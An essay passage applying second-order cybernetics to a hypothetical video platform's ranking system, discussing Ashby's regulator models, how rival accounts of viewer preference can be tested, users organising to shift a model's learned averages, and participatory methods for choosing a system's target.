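*Measuring the Machine* suggests another procedure, in which a benchmark's designers record on a form how they defined success, who rated the answers and what the data cover. Such forms are useful, and a company could adopt one immediately. But designers can fill one in without von Foerster's philosophy, so the forms support his advice more than his theory.

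### Observers without a purpose

In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, Mick Ashby objects to the concept of the observer. He argues that people observe things for a reason, and that the word "observer" hides that reason. Someone who watches a system to check that it obeys the law is an auditor, and someone who watches it to build a model is a modeller. Ashby compares an observer with no purpose to a person meditating with unfocused eyes.

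He would start instead from the models a regulator needs. A simple regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates, and a reflexive regulator also needs a model of itself. For example, the committee that sets US interest rates needs to know when it will next meet as well as how the economy works, because it should act differently if it can't meet again for six months. An ethical regulator needs a third model, of acceptable behaviour, so that it can veto unacceptable actions before they happen.

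On the video platform, the first model would predict watch time. The second would include the five seconds that the platform's own ranking adds. The third might block videos on a child's account after bedtime. Each model determines what someone has to observe. For example, an auditor enforcing the bedtime rule needs to know the time of day and the child's age, but not the watch time.

This is clearer than "observing systems", and a platform could build it. The objection is partly unfair to von Foerster, because the distinction he took from Pask is about purposes. Maturana's narrower idea of the observer doesn't help here because he derived it from biology, as *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse* (2009) explains, and biology doesn't distinguish an auditor from an advertiser.

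Ashby's scheme needs someone to write the model of acceptable behaviour, and for practical purposes he equates ethical behaviour with obeying a society's laws and rules. A platform can obey every law and still waste its visitors' time. A designer also states all three of the scheme's purposes for the system, so visitors have no more say in them than they had in the choice of watch time.

Ashby also complains that second-order cybernetics lets people recognise the need for ethical systems but doesn't enable them to build any, just as people can recognise that a pandemic calls for a vaccine without being able to make one. A related criticism is that von Foerster's ethical rule sets no limit on adding choices. Koering replies that this criticism would hold only if cybernetics were a system someone could build, which concedes the point for engineers, who have to build something.

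### Choosing between rival accounts

If every description depends on an observer, it may seem that nobody can say which of two descriptions is better. Suppose the platform's manager says that people prefer video A, and a critic says that A leads only because it is at the top. Von Foerster advised asking about the observers. Doing so would show that the manager sells advertising and the critic is writing a book, but either could still be right.

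The manager's and the critic's accounts lead to different predictions, though. If the staff swap the two equally good videos from the opening example, B will lead by five seconds, as only the critic expected. Both people can accept this result without giving up their purposes or claiming to observe the platform without a point of view.

Luhmann offered a constructivist explanation of why observers can't believe whatever they like. In a lecture that Zönnchen and colleagues quote, he said that resistance comes from a system's operations "resisting the operations of the same system". For example, the manager's expectation conflicts with the manager's reading of the new log, and one of them has to change. But this explanation leaves out the world's effect on the result, which von Foerster's account of sensing and moving included.

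Experiments can't settle disagreements about purposes. The manager and the critic may agree about the five seconds and still disagree about whether the platform should try to gain them. They may also have to choose between two self-confirming arrangements, such as A on top or B on top, and knowing the facts about both won't settle which to choose. A negotiation like the one Pask describes is more useful in these cases, as long as the parties don't also use it to settle factual questions, such as how long people watch.

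### Visitors who organise

Visitors can influence the platform's model without waiting for the company to offer a negotiation. Suppose the model learns the average watch time of videos with sign-language interpreters. In a typical week, other visitors watch such videos 100 times, for two minutes on average. A group that wants more of these videos adds 300 viewings of ten minutes each. The average rises to eight minutes, and the next model promotes the videos. The same 300 viewings would raise the average for cooking videos, which already have 100,000 viewings averaging five minutes, by less than a second.

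Machine-learning researchers call this algorithmic collective action. In 2023, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues developed a mathematical theory of it in which a group's success depends on its share of the data and on how rarely other people produce the same signal. They tested the theory on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs and found that a very small share of users could have considerable control over what a model learned.

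In Pask's terms, the group is stating its own purpose in a system that gave it no opportunity to do so. Second-order cybernetics could have suggested that users would try this, but it can't calculate how many users would be needed. But the tactic leaves watch time as the target and works by feeding the model misleading examples. The company could detect the pattern and discard those viewings, and a group of advertisers could use the same method.

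Participatory methods let people help choose a system's target. *Measuring the Machine* discusses "society-in-the-loop", the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan's proposal that the public should help to steer AI systems. In a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build models of their own preferences. The project used these models to cast votes on where a food charity should send its deliveries. Voting provides a way to reach a decision when thousands of people want different things, a problem that Pask's two-person conversation leaves open.

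Much of what second-order cybernetics recommends for designers is therefore already available in a more usable form. But Johnson points out that many participatory exercises treat people's values as fixed inputs. If the video platform let its visitors vote on a new target, many of their votes might reflect tastes they had formed over years of using a ranking that maximised watch time. To check for this, the company could separately count the votes of a comparison group that had long used a simple feed. If that group chose a different target, the ranking had probably influenced the other visitors' votes.
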